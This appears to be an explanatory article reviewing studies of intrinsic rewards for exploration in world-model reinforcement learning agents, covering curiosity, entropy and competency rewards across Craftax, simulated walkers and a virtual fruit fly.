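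A separate policy learns the task. During exploration, a reward predictor learns which states earn task rewards, and the task policy trains in imagination on its predictions. Neither the predictor nor the task policy affects the exploration policy or the world model. Keller and colleagues call the result "zero-shot" in the sense that the agent has not practised the task in the environment, though it does use any task rewards it received by chance while exploring. If an intrinsic reward never leads the agent to success, the predictor has little to learn from.

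Using one policy for both exploration and the task would make the results hard to interpret. *InDRiVE* (2025) trained a DreamerV3 agent for simulated driving and tested its exploration policy directly in unfamiliar towns. A poor result may mean that the world model is bad, or only that a policy trained to explore does not drive carefully. With separate policies, an agent can explore recklessly and still supply the experience for training a careful task policy. Separate policies also prevent the intrinsic reward from changing which behaviour is best for the task.

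In further tests, Keller and colleagues let the agent practise. They first discarded the old task policy and reward predictor, kept the world model and stored experience, and trained new task networks for 5,000 updates in imagination. Any advantage over an agent that started from scratch could therefore come only from the world model and stored experience.

### Curiosity works best overall

In 25 simulated movement tasks, agents received readings from their own joints instead of images and explored for a million steps. With many of the rewards, the task policies matched an agent trained on the task reward from the start. Craftax, a game in which players gather resources and make tools, was much harder. Some of its achievements require earlier ones. After exploring from images for five million steps, the best agent scored 51% as much as an agent trained on the task reward. A simple reward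 for prediction error did particularly well in Craftax, while many entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration.

Keller and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of Craftax rather than the use of images. A simulated walker that explored from images did nearly as well as one trained on the task. Movement follows regular physical laws that a world model can learn, whereas making a stone pickaxe in Craftax requires a long series of different steps.

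The researchers ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. With DreamerV3, the best four curiosity rewards averaged 83 and the four entropy rewards averaged 65. The best four competency rewards averaged 53 with NE-Dreamer. Taking the best four gives larger families an advantage, since curiosity had nine candidates and entropy only four. But family size cannot explain the whole result, because competency had eleven candidates and came last. The ranking also depends heavily on one simulated body, because four of the six settings used the same walker.

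Image reconstruction was generally the best way for agents to learn the state from images. With R2-Dreamer, a walker that received joint readings transferred well to new tasks. The best method thus depended on the type of observation as well as the reward.

The rankings also do not show that some rewards failed completely on some tasks. In a simulated kitchen, an agent rewarded by random network distillation (RND) learned to open the microwave every time. But no intrinsic reward led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a stove burner.

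### Faster learning after exploration

Exploration helped most clearly when agents practised Craftax for 500,000 steps. The agent that had explored with a reward called Never Give Up (NGU) scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many.

This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With them included, the NGU agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.11 million. The exploration would save steps overall if it served several tasks. With two tasks that benefited equally, the NGU agent would need 6 million steps in total and the other agent 6.22 million. Exploration could also be worthwhile for a single task if task rewards are hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge each attempt.

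NGU multiplies two measures of novelty. The first is high when a state differs from those earlier in the same episode. The second is RND's prediction error, which falls as the agent becomes familiar with a state across episodes. Keller and colleagues suggest that the first measure gives the agent a form of memory that Craftax requires, and that DreamerV3's own memory is not good enough.

One reason to doubt this explanation is that, while the exploration policy trains, NGU compares each imagined state only with earlier states in the same 15-step sequence. That is a short memory for a game where players have to collect materials long before they use them. Varying the memory length would test the explanation directly.

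### Simple rewards against elaborate ones

Many of the 24 rewards refine others on the list. The table compares six such pairs. Each figure is the advantage over an agent that started from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task, averaged over nine settings.

| Simpler reward | Gain | Related reward with more parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7% | ICM, which learns its own code by inferring actions | 12.8% |
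| Prediction error | 17.7% | C-TeC, which learns its own code by relating present to future states | 0.8% |
| Disagreement between five predictors | 19.8% | MAX, which compares full probability distributions | 18.0% |
| Disagreement between five predictors | 19.8% | CIG, which also accounts for earlier steps in the sequence | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% | NGU | 23.8% |
| APT variant, distance to similar states | −1.7% | Proto-RL, which also learns a set of typical states | 25.8% |

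The simpler reward did better in the first four comparisons and worse in the last two. Small differences, such as the one between disagreement and MAX, are weak evidence about the rewards because the implementations also differ in their networks and settings. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, had the highest gain in the table, although curiosity was the strongest family overall.

### When more imagination hurts

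Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained in imagination before the agent began to practise. For the walker that learned from images, more training improved performance both before and after practice. In Craftax, increasing training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but reduced the agent's gain from practice. At 500,000 updates, the initial score rose no further, and the score after practice was much worse.

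They attribute this to the model predicting familiar situations well but representing the next stages of the game poorly. A policy that trains for longer keeps more to what the model already covers, so it collects less of the experience that would improve the model. The controller that stopped imaginary monsters from firing had a related problem, because it too became very good at a game that differed from the real one.

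The longest training condition also differs in that its task networks trained throughout exploration, while the world model was changing. The networks in the two shorter conditions started fresh with a fixed model. The decline between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is therefore better evidence that imagination itself was harmful.

### Two progress rewards without a clear verdict

The study included two rewards for progress. γ-progress rewards a fall in prediction error relative to a slowly updated copy of the model. Empowerment Progress rewards an increase in how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can produce through its actions. Keller and colleagues plot both but do not discuss how either performed compared with prediction error, so the strong result for curiosity rewards as a family is not evidence for progress rewards in particular.

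Keller and colleagues also did not add a noisy TV to any environment, although progress should have its greatest advantage when one is present. The good results for simple prediction error therefore do not show that it would still work with a noisy TV present.

The study's version of γ-progress also differs from Schmidhuber's reward. When the exploration policy trains, the old and new predictors are compared on the same next state, as he required, but the world model generates that state. The reward therefore measures improvement in predicting the model's imagined states, which may differ from what the camera would record.

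The comparison includes almost none of the other compression rewards. One entropy reward, SMM, uses an autoencoder and gives higher rewards to states with a large reconstruction error and a long code, so it favours states that compress badly. None of the 24 favours states that compress well. None of them uses the fall in DreamerV3's own loss either, although that loss is close to a code length and the system keeps up to 500,000 steps of experience on which to compare an old model with a new one. A reward based on that fall would be close to the one Ha and Schmidhuber proposed in 2018.

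### Progress in a virtual fruit fly

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) reports separate figures for γ-progress and shares several researchers with the larger comparison. The team trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards and compared its behaviour with recordings of nine real flies. The simulated fly had vision, smell and a sense of its own body. Every tenth of a second it chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. It learned directly from experience with PPO, a standard algorithm, and did not plan with a world model.

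After training, the researchers held the simulated fly in place above a ball that turned as it walked, and switched off its vision and smell to match the experiment with real flies. They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance, using either recent movement or activity in the network (or in the real flies' brains). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

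| Fly or reward | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| γ-progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| NGU | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| ICM | 0 | 14,997 | – | – |
| RND | 0 | 0 | – | – |

With γ-progress, the simulated fly turned left about 35 times for every right turn, and it turned nearly three times as often as the real flies. Its movement predicted its next turn better than its internal activity did, while the reverse was true of real flies. It still behaved more like a fly than agents given any of several other curiosity rewards, which turned in only one direction or not at all. DIAYN matched the real flies best overall. It gives each policy a randomly chosen skill number and rewards behaviour that lets another network identify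 the number.

These results are weak evidence about progress rewards. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so chance may have decided whether it preferred left or right. The network that measured progress was updated only 245 times, on 256 transitions each time, for a total equal to about 0.1% of the agent's 50 million decisions. Resembling a fly is also a different goal from building a useful world model. DIAYN belongs to the competency family, which came last in the larger comparison.

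### Can a good state replace a refined reward?

Keller and colleagues suggest that a strong world model can supply much of the structure that exploration needs, so the reward can be simple. The results for prediction error partly support this. Burda and colleagues had found that prediction error worked badly on raw pixels, but DreamerV3 compresses the image before the reward module reads the model's memory, so ICM's extra filtering may have less to remove.

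All 24 rewards used a learned state. The study shows that more feature learning on top of such a state often brings no benefit, but it does not test whether the same refinements would help an agent with a poor state or with raw pixels. The success of NGU and Proto-RL also suggests that some additions remain useful, particularly those that track where the agent has been.

A good state also does not determine which unpredictable events are worth pursuing. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Keller, describes a simulated swimmer that received ICM's reward for prediction error. The swimmer twitched its joints in place and never approached a ball it could have played with. A compressor could not solve this by dropping the joints from the state, because the swimmer needs their positions. The reward would have to favour the ball once the swimmer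 had nothing more to learn from twitching.

An intrinsic reward matters less when the experience has already been collected. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, obtained diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded data. A robot in a building that nobody has filmed has no such recordings, so what its world model can learn still depends on where it explores to earn its reward.
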